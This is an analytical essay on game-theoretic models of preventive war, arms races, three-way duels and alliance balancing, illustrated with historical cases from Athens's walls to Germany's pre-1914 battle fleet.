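Both sides can prefer a division to war even when no division is safe from attack. With the first-strike weapon, a share of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would beat the 0.45 and 0.25 they can expect from fighting. But each could do better still by attacking while the other kept to the agreement, in which case A could expect 0.65 and B 0.45. Powell argues that the states have bargains worth making but no way to enforce them. He also describes a first-strike advantage as a kind of shift in power, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which makes the rival stronger.

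### Fighting to avoid a worse peace

B may have reason to attack if it will be much weaker later, even when striking first brings no advantage in itself.

Suppose two states, A and B, divide a benefit worth 1 in each of ten periods, such as years. If they fight, the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. Each has an even chance of winning now, and war does damage worth 1 to each side. A is about to finish a weapon that will make it stronger from the second period onward.

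If B attacks now, it can expect half of 10, less the cost of 1, which is 4. If it waits, the most that A can give it in the first period is the whole benefit, worth 1. In the other nine periods it gets whatever share the stronger A allows. If that share is *y*, B attacks when

1 + 9*y* < 4,

which means when *y* will be below one third.

A would gladly promise B more than a third, since both would gain from avoiding the war. But once A has the weapon, it can insist on giving B less, and B will accept any deal better than fighting on worse terms. B can foresee this. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept, and that it can have this motive without fearing a future attack. Neither side in the example misjudges the odds or wants war for its own sake.

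Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary that they would not use their growing power to press too hard in the Balkans. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have reason to press harder, so the promise would have been pointless. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

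How far B's military prospects must fall before it attacks depends on which state gets the savings from avoiding war. In Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands, so it keeps all the savings, and the declining state gets only what it could win by fighting. In the ten-period example, B would then attack if its later chance of winning would be below four in nine, or 44%. At exactly four in nine, fighting for the remaining nine periods would bring B 4 minus the cost of 1, leaving 3, which equals a third of the benefit in each period. In Powell's model the declining state makes the offers. If B keeps all the savings, it attacks only if its later chance will be below two in nine, or 22%.

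According to Powell's general condition, this kind of war follows if what the rising state could secure by fighting grows by more than the *bargaining surplus* from one period to the next. The surplus is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the example it is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, which is also what the two sides together would lose by fighting.

Whether B attacks therefore depends on the speed of the shift in power as well as its size. Suppose that B makes the offers and that A's chance of winning jumps from 50% to 80% after the first period. This raises what A can secure by fighting from 4 to 6.2, which is more than the surplus allows, so B attacks. If A's chance instead rises to 80% in three steps of ten percentage points, B keeps the peace because it can take most of the benefit while A is still catching up.

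The same problem can arise when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. A war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. But when Fearon modeled such concessions, he found that states need not fight if they can trade land in pieces small enough that no single one changes the odds of winning a war by much. A weapon that is useless until it is finished may be harder to bargain over than land, because a state cannot hand it over in small pieces.

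These examples are highly simplified. They treat each state as a single decision maker that cares only about the average result, so it values a 50% chance of getting everything the same as getting half for certain. Both sides know the odds and the costs. No third party can help either side, B cannot arm in response, and A cannot reassure B by giving up some of its power.

The examples also assume that a war settles the dispute permanently, but many attacks would only delay a weapon. Suppose a benefit of 1 is divided each period, and B gets half of it before A has the weapon and a fifth afterward, so each period of delay is worth 0.3 to B. If B loses 1 by striking, the strike must delay the weapon by at least four periods to be worthwhile.

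### Hidden programs and uncertain timing

In the ten-period example, A's weapon arrives on a known date, and A has no choice in the matter. Real states usually choose whether to build a weapon, and their rivals may not see them building it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such investments. If B can see perfectly whether A is investing, the threat of a preventive war deters A, and peace holds. If B cannot, A may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Since B knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists.

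Debs and Monteiro compare the power a state would gain by arming with the cost of the investment and the losses from a preventive war. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapon would gain state A 0.3 and cost 0.05 to build, and that A and its rival B would lose a total of 0.2 in a preventive war. B would rather fight than let A have the weapon. If B were sure to notice the program, A would have no reason to start it. But if B has only an even chance of noticing, A would spend 0.05 for an expected gain of 0.15, leaving aside its losses in a war. On the same basis, B would have to notice more than five times in six for A to expect a loss from the program.

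Often a state knows that another has a program but not how close it is to success. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a state that already has a new weapon while another tries to copy it. The state with the weapon may attack first to protect its monopoly. As in the earlier models, the shift in power has to be larger than the total costs of war, but it also has to be likely to happen soon.

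Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.9 while it has a monopoly, and with probability 0.5 once B has the weapon too. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on, and both sides value a benefit in the next period at 90% of the same benefit now. By fighting, A can expect 0.8 a period. If B offers A everything, worth 1 a period, to delay a war, A gains an extra 0.2 this period by waiting. But if B then gets the weapon, it can insist on a share of 0.4, which leaves A with 0.6. Compared with having fought, A would lose 0.2 in every later period, a total loss worth 1.8 today. A therefore attacks only if B's chance of getting the weapon before the next period is more than 0.2 divided by 1.8, or about 11%.

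Programs usually get closer to success over time. If B's chance of success starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points each period, A waits for five periods and attacks at the start of the sixth. By then there is a 27% chance that B already has the weapon, since B may, as Bas and Coe put it, get lucky. Because A attacks only when B seems close enough to success, B has a reason to hide its progress even when A knows about the program. A can't rely on B's statements, because B would describe its progress as slow whether or not it was. Inspections that A can verify may reassure it.

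One of Bas and Coe's examples is New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, where European traders brought muskets to some Maori tribes before others. Tribes with muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them. Bas and Coe argue that they attacked preventively, before their neighbors could get muskets too.

War can also break out before either side has the weapon. The risk then depends on how unequal the two states' prospects are. If both are equally likely to get the weapon, and it would help each by the same amount, the possible shifts cancel out. But suppose that one state has a 30% chance of getting it in the next period and the other has 10%, that being the only one to have it would raise a state's chance of winning a war by 40 percentage points, and that the odds would stay the same if both got it. The state that is behind should then expect its chance of winning to fall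 by 8 points on average. It has more reason to fight now if it expects a war later anyway, once one side has the weapon and wants to stop the other from getting it. So the declining state may fear a future war as well as a bad peace. That fear of war is absent from Fearon's model because power there shifts only one way.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a later model in which one state sees another's nuclear program imperfectly. That state waits to attack until the program seems about to succeed. Sometimes it waits too long and the weapon takes it by surprise, and it may also attack by mistake.

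Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes a test of the model on 219 cases. States made preventive attacks in about 6% of cases where estimates put success less than four years away, and in 1.9% of cases where it seemed further off. They were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. This fits the prediction about timing, but states usually did not attack even when success seemed near.

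Bas and Coe warn that better monitoring may encourage proliferation, because a state that sees little progress in another's program may relax and give it time to succeed. Debs and Monteiro reach a different conclusion, that transparency brings peace, because the observer in their model can see the decision to build a weapon and so deter it. In Bas and Coe's model, the observer expects the other state to have a program, and better information mainly helps it decide when to act.

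Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the state that keeps it, because a rival cannot take account of strength it does not know about. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Fearon argues that they could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed simple claims about the army's quality, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Japan went to war after Russia had refused several offers of compromise.

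Learning about a rival can be dangerous even if nobody attacks. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which states can go faster by neglecting safety, at the risk of an accident that would harm everyone. States cut back on safety when they learn they are close in capability, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. In the model, the race is safer when each side's capability is public than when it is private, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. These results concern the risk of accidents, not the risk of a preventive attack.

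### Is a stronger offense always worse?

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that two states become worse off as attacking gets easier, as the arguments so far suggest, but only up to a point. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. When defense is strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack. As offense grows stronger, each state has to spend more on arms to keep the peace, until war becomes the only outcome.

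Beyond that point, a still stronger offense can make the states better off on average. Wars are cheaper because they are shorter and more decisive. States also spend less on arms, because attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army. Once the war is over, the winner has no rival left and no longer needs to arm. Welfare is therefore U-shaped, highest when defense is strong, lowest when neither offense nor defense has a great advantage, and somewhat higher again when offense is very strong.

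To see how this could happen, suppose that each state has an income of 100 a year. With a strong defense, it spends 5 on arms and keeps 95. In the middle, it has to spend 40 to keep the peace and is left with 60. With a very strong offense, the two fight a quick war. The winner takes both incomes, less 60 a year for the lasting cost of the war, and has 140. The loser has nothing. The average is 70, which is better than 60. (These figures are made up, and the model itself is more complicated.)

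The average covers both states, although one of them no longer exists. A government that puts survival first, as Waltz assumes states do, would be very unlikely to choose an even chance of destruction over an expensive peace. The result is more relevant to someone who cares about the people of both countries, but only if the winner governs the loser's people well.

Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, where warlords fought one another for more than a century until new weapons and better military organization allowed three successive leaders to unify the country around 1600. They also cite China, where the state of Qin used improved siege technology to conquer its rivals in nine years. Van Evera treats the same Chinese wars as evidence that a strong offense makes fighting more savage. Both could be right, because Bressler and colleagues also count the benefits of unification after the fighting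 stops.

The paper urges caution about its own result. States are best off when defense is strong, and leaders often overestimate how easy an attack will be. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as did Iraq over Iran in 1980, but both wars were costly and lasted years. The model also includes only two states. In a multipolar world, the winner of a decisive war would still have to arm against the other states, so it would lose much of the benefit of winning.

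The expense of an armed peace can be a reason to attack. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it now. A weapon that forces a rival to spend heavily every year may therefore endanger the state that holds it, even if the rival could afford to keep up.

### Why first-strike advantages rarely exceed the costs of war

A first-strike advantage can rule out peace by itself only if it is larger than both sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this has happened often. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he finds no sign that they expected one side to attack whatever settlement they reached. They had been at peace with the same weapons until then. They began to worry about losing the first blow only quite late in the crisis, and they saw serious political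 disadvantages in striking first. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching page, likewise concludes that such advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war.

In Powell's version of the model, war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If it destroys 30%, peace becomes impossible only if striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than about 43 percentage points. If it destroys half, even certain victory for whoever attacks first would not rule out peace. Wars between great powers can easily be that destructive.

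Smaller first-strike advantages still make war more likely, because they leave less room for agreement. In the example with costs of 0.15 each, if A had an even chance of winning no matter who struck first, both sides would prefer peace to war as long as A's share was between 0.35 and 0.65. If A's chance was 0.6 when it struck first and 0.4 when its rival did, that range would be only a third as wide. A narrower range makes a modest misjudgment of what the other side will accept more likely to end in war. Fearon thinks something like this happened in 1914, when a few steps meant to show resolve were enough to commit both sides.

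A weapon that could really disarm the other side might be an exception, because it would raise the attacker's chance of winning and also reduce the attacker's losses, since the victim would have little left to strike back with. The fact that peace survived earlier first-strike advantages is therefore weak evidence that it would survive this one.

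## When do several rivals join forces against the strongest?

So far the holder has faced a single rival. When there are several, a stronger weapon can also hurt the holder by changing which state the others worry about. A state that was focused on another rival may turn on the holder instead. Game theorists have studied this with a simple model, a gunfight among three people.

### Why the best shot may not survive

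A *truel* is a duel with three participants, each of whom wants to be the last one standing. It appeared in a book of puzzles in 1946, and in 1954 the American economist Martin Shubik used a version of it to ask whether the fittest necessarily survive. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analyze a game with Shubik's rules. In each round, a randomly chosen survivor picks a target and shoots, and the rounds continue until only one player remains. All the players know how accurate the others are.

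A player's choice of target matters only if the shot hits, because the shooter then faces the remaining opponent in a duel. Each player therefore does best to shoot at the opponent who would be harder to beat in that duel. With random turns, a player's chance of winning a duel is its own accuracy divided by the sum of both accuracies, so everyone shoots at the more accurate opponent.

Suppose A hits 75% of the time, B 80% and C 50%. C wins 40% of duels with A but only 38% of duels with B, so it would rather face A last and shoots at B. A also shoots at B, and B shoots at A. To win, A needs B to fall first, which happens 61% of the time, and then to beat C, which happens 60% of the time. A's overall chance is about 37%.

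Then A practices until it never misses. C would now win only 33% of duels with A, so it switches its fire from B to A. Only A now shoots at B, so the chance that B falls first drops to 43%. Better aim helps A in the final duel, which it wins 67% of the time, but its overall chance of winning falls to 29%. If C had kept shooting at B, the same improvement would have raised A's overall chance to 43%.

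Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, gives a general formula. If the accuracies from highest to lowest are *x*, *y* and *z*, the best shot wins with probability

*x*² / ((*x* + *y* + *z*)(*x* + *z*)),

and the second best with probability *y* / (*x* + *y* + *z*). Only the ratios between the accuracies matter. Shooting more often therefore helps in the same way as better aim. A player that never misses and gets twice as many turns as each opponent does as well as if it could score two hits per turn.

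| A's expected hits per turn | C shoots at | A's chance of winning | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | B | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 0.79 | B | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| 0.81 | A | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 1.00 | A | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 1.32 | A | 37% | 31% | 33% |
| 2.00 | A | 48% | 24% | 27% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

A's chance falls only at the moment when it overtakes B. Each further improvement raises it again, and it returns to its old level of 37% at about 1.32 expected hits per turn, so A is worse off for overtaking B until it reaches that point and better off beyond it.

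B and C can produce this result without an agreement, because each has its own reasons to shoot at A. Once A has fallen, they shoot at each other. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) describes a 1997 article in which Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams compared many versions of the game. They found that "the weakness of being the best marksman" and the fragility of pacts both persisted under a variety of rules.

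The best shot does worse as the number of opponents grows, because all of them aim at it. Amengual and Toral find this in simulations with randomly drawn accuracies, and a simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose A's opponents are all equally accurate, and A is twice as accurate as each of them. A wins 67% of the time against one opponent, 33% against two, 13% against three and 4% against four. Just to get an equal share of the wins, A needs to be twice as accurate as each opponent when it faces two, 3.3 times as accurate when it faces three, and nearly five times when it faces four.

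Being the best shot is not always a handicap, however. Archetti (2011) shows in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* that the weakest of three players can be the favorite only if it is more than about 41% as accurate as the strongest. When Amengual and Toral matched players of every level in a league, the most accurate players still won the most three-way duels. The handicap is worst for a player that is only slightly more accurate than opponents who are themselves dangerous.

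Ferguson asks what accuracy three players would choose if they picked in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. The first picks 50%, the second 100%, and the third slightly less than 50%. The third player is free to choose nearly perfect aim but does better with the lower accuracy, winning about 42% of the time, more than either of the others.

### What the gunfight leaves out

Skill with a gun gives a player no protection in Shubik's game, but Archetti also studies a version in which better shooters are harder to hit. Suppose, for example, that a shooter's chance of hitting falls by a fifth of the target's accuracy, so that a player who never misses is 20 percentage points harder to hit than one who can't shoot at all. A's improvement from 75% to 100% then lowers its chance of winning only from 38% to 36%. With a little more protection, the improvement would not lower A's chance at all.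 This fits the two-state models, which suggested that weapons are less dangerous to have when they also shield their holder.

A winner in the gunfight also gains nothing from its victims, whereas a conqueror may take over the loser's people and factories. Amengual and Toral describe a version closer to conquest, in which players try to convert one another to an opinion instead of shooting, so each success adds a supporter. With success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, the strongest player is now narrowly the favorite, and its opinion wins 39% of the time, compared with 38% for the second strongest and 23% for the weakest.

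The weakest player may gain by holding fire if the players shoot in a fixed order, but nobody gains by it if turns are random. *Truel in the Sun* describes a puzzle in which Arnold, who hits 30% of the time, shoots first, followed by Bert, who always hits, and Charlie, who hits half the time. Arnold wins 28% of the time if he shoots at Bert and 21% if he shoots at Charlie. His best plan is to shoot into the air. Bert then kills Charlie, who is the greater danger to him, and Arnold has one shot at Bert, which gives him a 30% chance of winning. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, simulated a million such fights for each of many combinations of accuracy. They found that the weakest player is the favorite in far more of these combinations if it holds fire until one of the others is gone, much as buck-passing states do.

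The truel differs most from world politics in that only one player can survive. Several states can usually coexist, and most would rather do so than fight to the end. Kilgour and Brams found that if players are allowed to hold fire, all of them may survive, even with unlimited bullets, because none wants to shoot first. The truel is therefore better evidence about whom states would fight than about whether they would fight at all. Its players also cannot surrender to the strongest or join it, though weak states often do.

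### What makes a strong state threatening?

Some theories of alliances treat power as the main thing that makes a state dangerous. Kenneth Waltz held that a state that accumulates too much power provokes other states to oppose it. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes a phrase for this idea, "success leads to failure".

Another American political scientist, Stephen Walt, argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats, not against power alone. In this *balance of threat* theory, a state's size, wealth and population make it more threatening, but so do its proximity, its ability to attack, and signs that it intends to. Walt's standard example is the Cold War, when the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, yet more states allied with the Americans than against them because Soviet intentions looked more aggressive.

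In Walt's theory, the kind of advance matters. A weapon that can destroy other states' forces makes its holder more threatening at once, even if its economy and population have not grown. A better way to protect cities against disease would make a state stronger in the long run without alarming other states much. Distance usually makes a strong state less frightening, but it helps less if the weapon can reach any target on Earth.

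Intentions are the hardest part to judge. A state that has the weapon and a peaceful record can expect less opposition than one that has recently invaded a neighbor. But a good record is less reassuring when rivals fear what later leaders will do with the weapon, which is the commitment problem again. Walt's theory is also easier to apply to the past than to the future, because once an alliance has formed, an observer can usually find a threat to explain it. According to Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, critics see refinements like Walt's as new definitions meant to rescue a flawed theory.

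### Joining, waiting or siding with the strong

Even a state that feels threatened may not join a coalition. Suppose it puts the value of stopping the holder at *V*, and joining would cost it *k* in money, lives and risk. If the holder would be stopped with probability *q* without its help and *r* with it, joining is worthwhile only when

(*r* − *q*) × *V* > *k*.

Whether a state joins depends on how much its help would raise the chance of success. If *V* is 100 and *k* is 20, its help must raise that chance by more than 20 percentage points to make joining worthwhile. The figures below are invented.

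| Situation | Chance of stopping the holder without this state | Chance with it | Difference | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can probably manage alone | 75% | 85% | 10 points | Stays out |
| Others need its help | 30% | 65% | 35 points | Joins |
| The holder is too strong for everyone | 2% | 10% | 8 points | Stays out or sides with the holder |

When others can probably manage alone, a state has reason to pass the buck and leave the fighting to them. It can also *free-ride*, enjoying the safety that others provide. If every rival reasons like this, no coalition forms, although all of them would be better off with one. In the truel, more opponents mean more guns pointing at the best shot, because shooting requires no sacrifice. But when fighting requires large sacrifices, each additional rival is one more state that the others can hope will fight in their place.

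When the holder is too strong, a state may prefer *bandwagoning*, siding with the threatening power instead of opposing it. Walt expects this mainly from very weak states, which can add little to a coalition and would suffer badly if they resisted. Schweller thinks the usual explanation is too narrow, because states also bandwagon for gain. Fiammenghi points out that many countries sided with France during the Napoleonic Wars because they feared reprisals, hoped for territory, or both.

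Rewards can break up a coalition that fear alone would have held together. In the table, the state whose help is needed expects to gain 35 and lose 20 by joining, a net gain of 15. If the holder offers it territory worth 20 to stay out, it does better by accepting. But the offer works only if the state believes the holder will let it keep the territory afterward, which is hard to believe of a holder whose weapon could disarm everyone.

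**Beliefs about attack and defense.** Whether other states can manage without help depends partly on how easy it is to attack. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) starts from a gap in Waltz's theory, which implies that states in a multipolar world tend to make one of two opposite mistakes, but not which one. One is buck-passing, in which states leave others to confront a threat. The other is *chain-ganging*, in which states tie themselves to their allies like prisoners chained together, so that one ally's war pulls in all the rest.

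Christensen and Snyder argue that alliances in Europe depended on whether leaders thought offense or defense had the advantage, an idea they take from Jervis. When leaders believed that attackers could win quickly, they supported their allies unconditionally, because if an ally fell, they would be next and would have little time to prepare. When they believed that defenders could hold out, they free-rode, letting others fight at first so that they could join later, when both sides were tired. Christensen and Snyder limit the claim to Europe's checkerboard geography, in which a state's neighbors tend to be its rivals and its neighbors' neighbors its friends.

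The more quickly rivals think a state with a disarming weapon could defeat them one at a time, the riskier it is for any of them to wait. A weapon that seems to make conquest fast may therefore do more to hold together a coalition against its holder than an equally powerful but slower one.

The evidence for chain-ganging is disputed. The main example given is the First World War, but *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the war was not a case of it and that the theory's logic is flawed. The paper draws on research showing that alliances can also restrain their members. A state that depends on its ally has reason to keep the ally out of trouble, and may refuse to support a reckless move. If so, a strong offense may produce close alliances without causing war.

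*Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* applies the buck-passing half of the theory to Asia. Richey thinks defense has the advantage there, so American allies facing a conflict are more likely to pass the buck than to be dragged in. Because this is a forecast, it does not yet test the theory.

**Sudden changes of side.** Alliances can also spread when states befriend their enemies' enemies. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay, 2022) models states linked by friendship and hostility. Each relationship tends to return to its ordinary state, such as mild dislike over a border, but it is also influenced by the two states' other friends and enemies. States with a common enemy grow closer, and a state becomes hostile to its friends' enemies.

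As the second force grows stronger, little changes at first, but then the whole network tips from peace into war between two blocs. Morrison and colleagues suggest that a technology believed to favor offense is one thing that could strengthen this force, because it makes states care more about who would stand with whom. Networks that are already split into hostile camps tip sooner. The change is also hard to reverse. For example, a network might tip into war when the force reaches 10 and return to peace only when it falls below 6. A holder that provoked two hostile blocs would then need to do more than undo its last step to restore peace. The model assumes that technology can strengthen this force, so it can't be used as evidence that technology does.

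### How often have coalitions formed?

Most thinking about balancing comes from European history, which supports the idea better than the history of other regions does. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied great-power alliances over the last five centuries to see whether coalitions against the leading state became more frequent and larger as that state grew more powerful. They treated Europe and the global maritime system separately, since one state might lead on land and another at sea.

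In Europe, great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to *hegemony*, or dominance over the rest of the system, but not against weaker leading land powers. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) attribute this finding to their earlier research. It suggests that rivals join forces against the strongest state only when it looks as if it could soon control them all.

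At sea, Levy and Thompson (2010) found nearly the opposite. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* reports that when power in the global system was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Great powers formed more alliances with the leading sea power than against it, and those alliances were larger. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. They are therefore not puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

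The British navy could not conquer territory inland, so a continental state could tolerate its dominance but not that of an army next door. A weapon that can disarm other states from a great distance has the reach of a fleet, but it threatens their survival as an army does. If states react to that threat, they would probably treat the weapon's holder like a dominant European land power. If they react instead to what the holder seems to want, they might still treat a trading state with such a weapon more like Britain.

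Outside Europe, balancing has often failed. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The balance of power in world history* collects studies of other state systems, including ancient India and China, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia up to 1900. Fiammenghi takes this work to show that balancing can fail across a whole system. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, calls it a puzzle that for a thousand years balancing has kept any state from dominating Europe, while hegemonies arose on other continents, such as Qin's in ancient China.

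The American political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four volumes of research on balance-of-power theory. In a Duck of Minerva post on his conclusions, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he wrote that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, he allows that a weak version might be saved, but thinks realists would do better with a broader account of how states compete for power.

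Counting the states on each side can understate how much they balanced against the strongest. Many small states sided with Napoleon, but Denmark and Saxony mattered little, as Fiammenghi notes, while Austria, Britain and Russia repeatedly put French security at risk. A count would still suggest that Europe failed to balance, especially since Austria in 1809 and Russia in 1812 fought Napoleon on land almost alone. A leading state may also hold back because it fears a coalition, so the coalition never forms and a count misses the deterrent effect of that fear.

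These studies are also not a direct test of whether technological advances provoke attacks, because they measure power in general, and a state can become powerful through population, wealth or conquest without any new technology. Many alliances are also defensive. A state whose rivals promise to defend one another has less freedom, but it is not under attack. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether rivals will form alliances than on whether they will strike before a weapon is ready.

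### How large a lead is too large to oppose?

Fiammenghi proposes that as a state's power grows, its security rises, falls, and then rises again. At first, more power makes the state safer because it deters rivals and attracts allies. Beyond what he calls the *security threshold*, more power makes the state less safe because others begin to unite against it. If the state grows stronger still, it may reach an *absolute security threshold*, beyond which no coalition could defeat it. Resistance is then pointless, so others side with it and its security rises again. Similarly, in the truel, A's chance of winning rises until A overtakes B, drops, and then recovers.

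Fiammenghi treats the state's own allies as an important part of the turning point. While they face a serious enemy, they welcome a strong partner. Once the alliance can deter that enemy, further growth in the partner's power adds little to their protection and gives the partner more control over them. Eventually they fear the partner more than the enemy, and some leave. Neutral states also have to choose a side when they see that the stronger side might soon win outright. In the truel, C makes the same switch when A becomes more dangerous to it than B.

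His first two examples each compare one country at different times. France was safer in 1739 and 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, than in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe. Germany was safer in 1887, at the center of Bismarck's system of agreements, than in 1905 or 1908, when it was much stronger and the powers of the later Triple Entente were growing closer. His examples for the third part of the curve are Macedon and Rome, whose resources were too great for the Greek city-states to match.

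The curve is idealized, and nobody can know in advance where its thresholds lie. A government that thinks it is about to become unbeatable may instead be at the most dangerous point. Fiammenghi also assumes that rivals cannot do much by arming on their own. If they can copy the new technology quickly, the state that holds it may never reach the third part of the curve. In the German case, diplomacy changed along with power. Bismarck's successors were less careful than he was, so German strength may not be the only reason rivals joined forces.

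The evidence suggests that rivals are most likely to join forces against a leader that is close to dominating them but still beatable, threatens their territory and survival more than their trade, and has given them reason to doubt its intentions. Its rivals also have to believe that each of them is needed and that waiting will make things worse. The European findings on land powers support the near-dominance condition best. The claims about each rival being needed and about beliefs in a strong offense rest more on theory and a few disputed cases. A leader has a better chance of keeping its rivals apart if it can reward neutral states or convince them that they are not next.

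A very large technological jump may carry its holder past the dangerous middle of the curve, depending on what rivals can see. In the truel, suppose again that A hits 75% of the time, but that A will get a better gun, with two expected hits per turn, as soon as one player falls. If B and C don't know this, C keeps shooting at B, and A's chance of winning rises from 37% to 49%. If they do know, C expects to win only 20% of duels with the better-armed A, compared with 38% against B. C therefore shoots at A before the better gun arrives, and A's chance of winning falls to 29%.

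## What happened to powers that sought a military edge before 1945?

Unlike the players in a truel, real governments rarely know the odds. They have to judge a rival's advance from rumors, budgets and newspapers while reacting to many other events. Four powers that sought a military edge before nuclear weapons existed fared very differently: Athens after the Persian invasion, Germany when it built a battle fleet, Russia before 1914, and Prussia in the wars of 1866 and 1870.

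### The walls of Athens

In 479 BCE the Greeks drove out a Persian army that had left most of Athens in ruins. When the Athenians prepared to rebuild their city walls, Sparta, the strongest Greek power on land, sent envoys to ask them not to, according to the Athenian historian Thucydides in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation). The envoys also wanted Athens to help pull down the walls of other cities outside the Peloponnese, Sparta's region. They argued that a returning Persian army could use a walled city as a base, as it had just used Thebes.

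Thucydides thought the Spartans were hiding their real reason for objecting to the wall. He writes that they would have liked no city to have walls, but acted mainly because Athens's new navy and its daring against the Persians had alarmed their allies. He does not explain why people afraid of a navy would object to a wall, but a likely reason is that the wall made the navy more dangerous. Sparta's army could march on an unwalled Athens and force it to give way, but behind a wall the Athenians could use their fleet with less fear of that army. Themistocles, the politician behind the rebuilding, reasoned similarly about Piraeus, the port of Athens. According to Thucydides, he wanted walls there so thick that a few men unfit for other service could hold them while everyone else joined the fleet.

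Athens was most exposed while its wall was high enough to notice but too low to defend. Themistocles went to Sparta and told the Athenians to hold back his fellow envoys until the wall was high enough to defend. Men, women and children built it from whatever they could find, including columns from tombs. Themistocles put off meeting the Spartan authorities by saying he was waiting for his colleagues. When travelers reported that the wall was rising, he advised the Spartans to ignore rumors and send reliable people to look. They did, and the Athenians detained the inspectors at his secret request, so that Sparta would have to let him and his colleagues go home. He waited until then to announce that Athens had its wall.

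The Spartans showed no anger, though Thucydides supposes that they felt "secret annoyance". He attributes their calm partly to goodwill toward Athens for its part in the war. Thucydides was not yet born at the time and was guessing at their motives, but his guess is plausible. To stop the wall by force, Sparta would have had to attack its most useful ally while the war with Persia was still going on.

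The wall strengthened Athens for a long time. Athens led a naval alliance that became an empire, and Thucydides records that about twenty years after building the first wall, it began the Long Walls, which joined the city to the sea. He blamed the war with Sparta, which began in 431 BCE, on the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's fear of it. Sparta won in 404 BCE and made Athens tear down the Long Walls and those of Piraeus. Sparta had feared Athens's fleet, empire and revenues as well as its walls, so the defeat is weak evidence that building the first wall was a mistake.

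### Germany's battle fleet and the "danger zone"

Germany began building a large battle fleet under navy laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the program, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would risk too much by fighting it, though he did not expect to match the British navy, the largest in the world. The Imperial Naval Office's *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memo from its budget department, argues that Germany had too few ships and bases overseas to cut off British trade. But Britain had no army able to protect the country if its home fleet lost a battle, so a German fleet that could take on the home fleet would make Germany safe from a British attack. The office expected the second law to raise German strength from one third of the British battle fleet to two thirds.

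German naval planners thought that Britain could not keep its lead, since it had so many old ships to replace and struggled to recruit sailors. According to Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be sure of beating a German fleet of 60, and Tirpitz believed that it could neither pay for so many nor find the crews.

The German fleet would deter Britain only once it was large enough. Until then, it would worry Britain but be unable to survive a British attack. Tirpitz called this window of vulnerability the "danger zone". According to the historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi, Tirpitz noted in February 1905 that the next five years would be the most dangerous for Germany.

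In 1807, during the Napoleonic Wars, Britain attacked Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, to keep the Danish fleet out of French hands. In the early 1900s many Germans, including their leaders, feared a similar attack on Kiel, their naval base on the Baltic. *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* (Dunley, 2015) describes how British talk fed this fear. Late in 1904 Fisher, the new professional head of the Royal Navy, apparently told King Edward VII that British ships should go to Kiel and take the German fleet. Newspapers with links to Fisher recommended a strike before that fleet became a serious threat. On Christmas Eve the German chancellor told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack. The Kaiser quietly prepared for one, and overruled his army's chief of staff to set troops aside for seizing Denmark, which controls the entrance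 to the Baltic.

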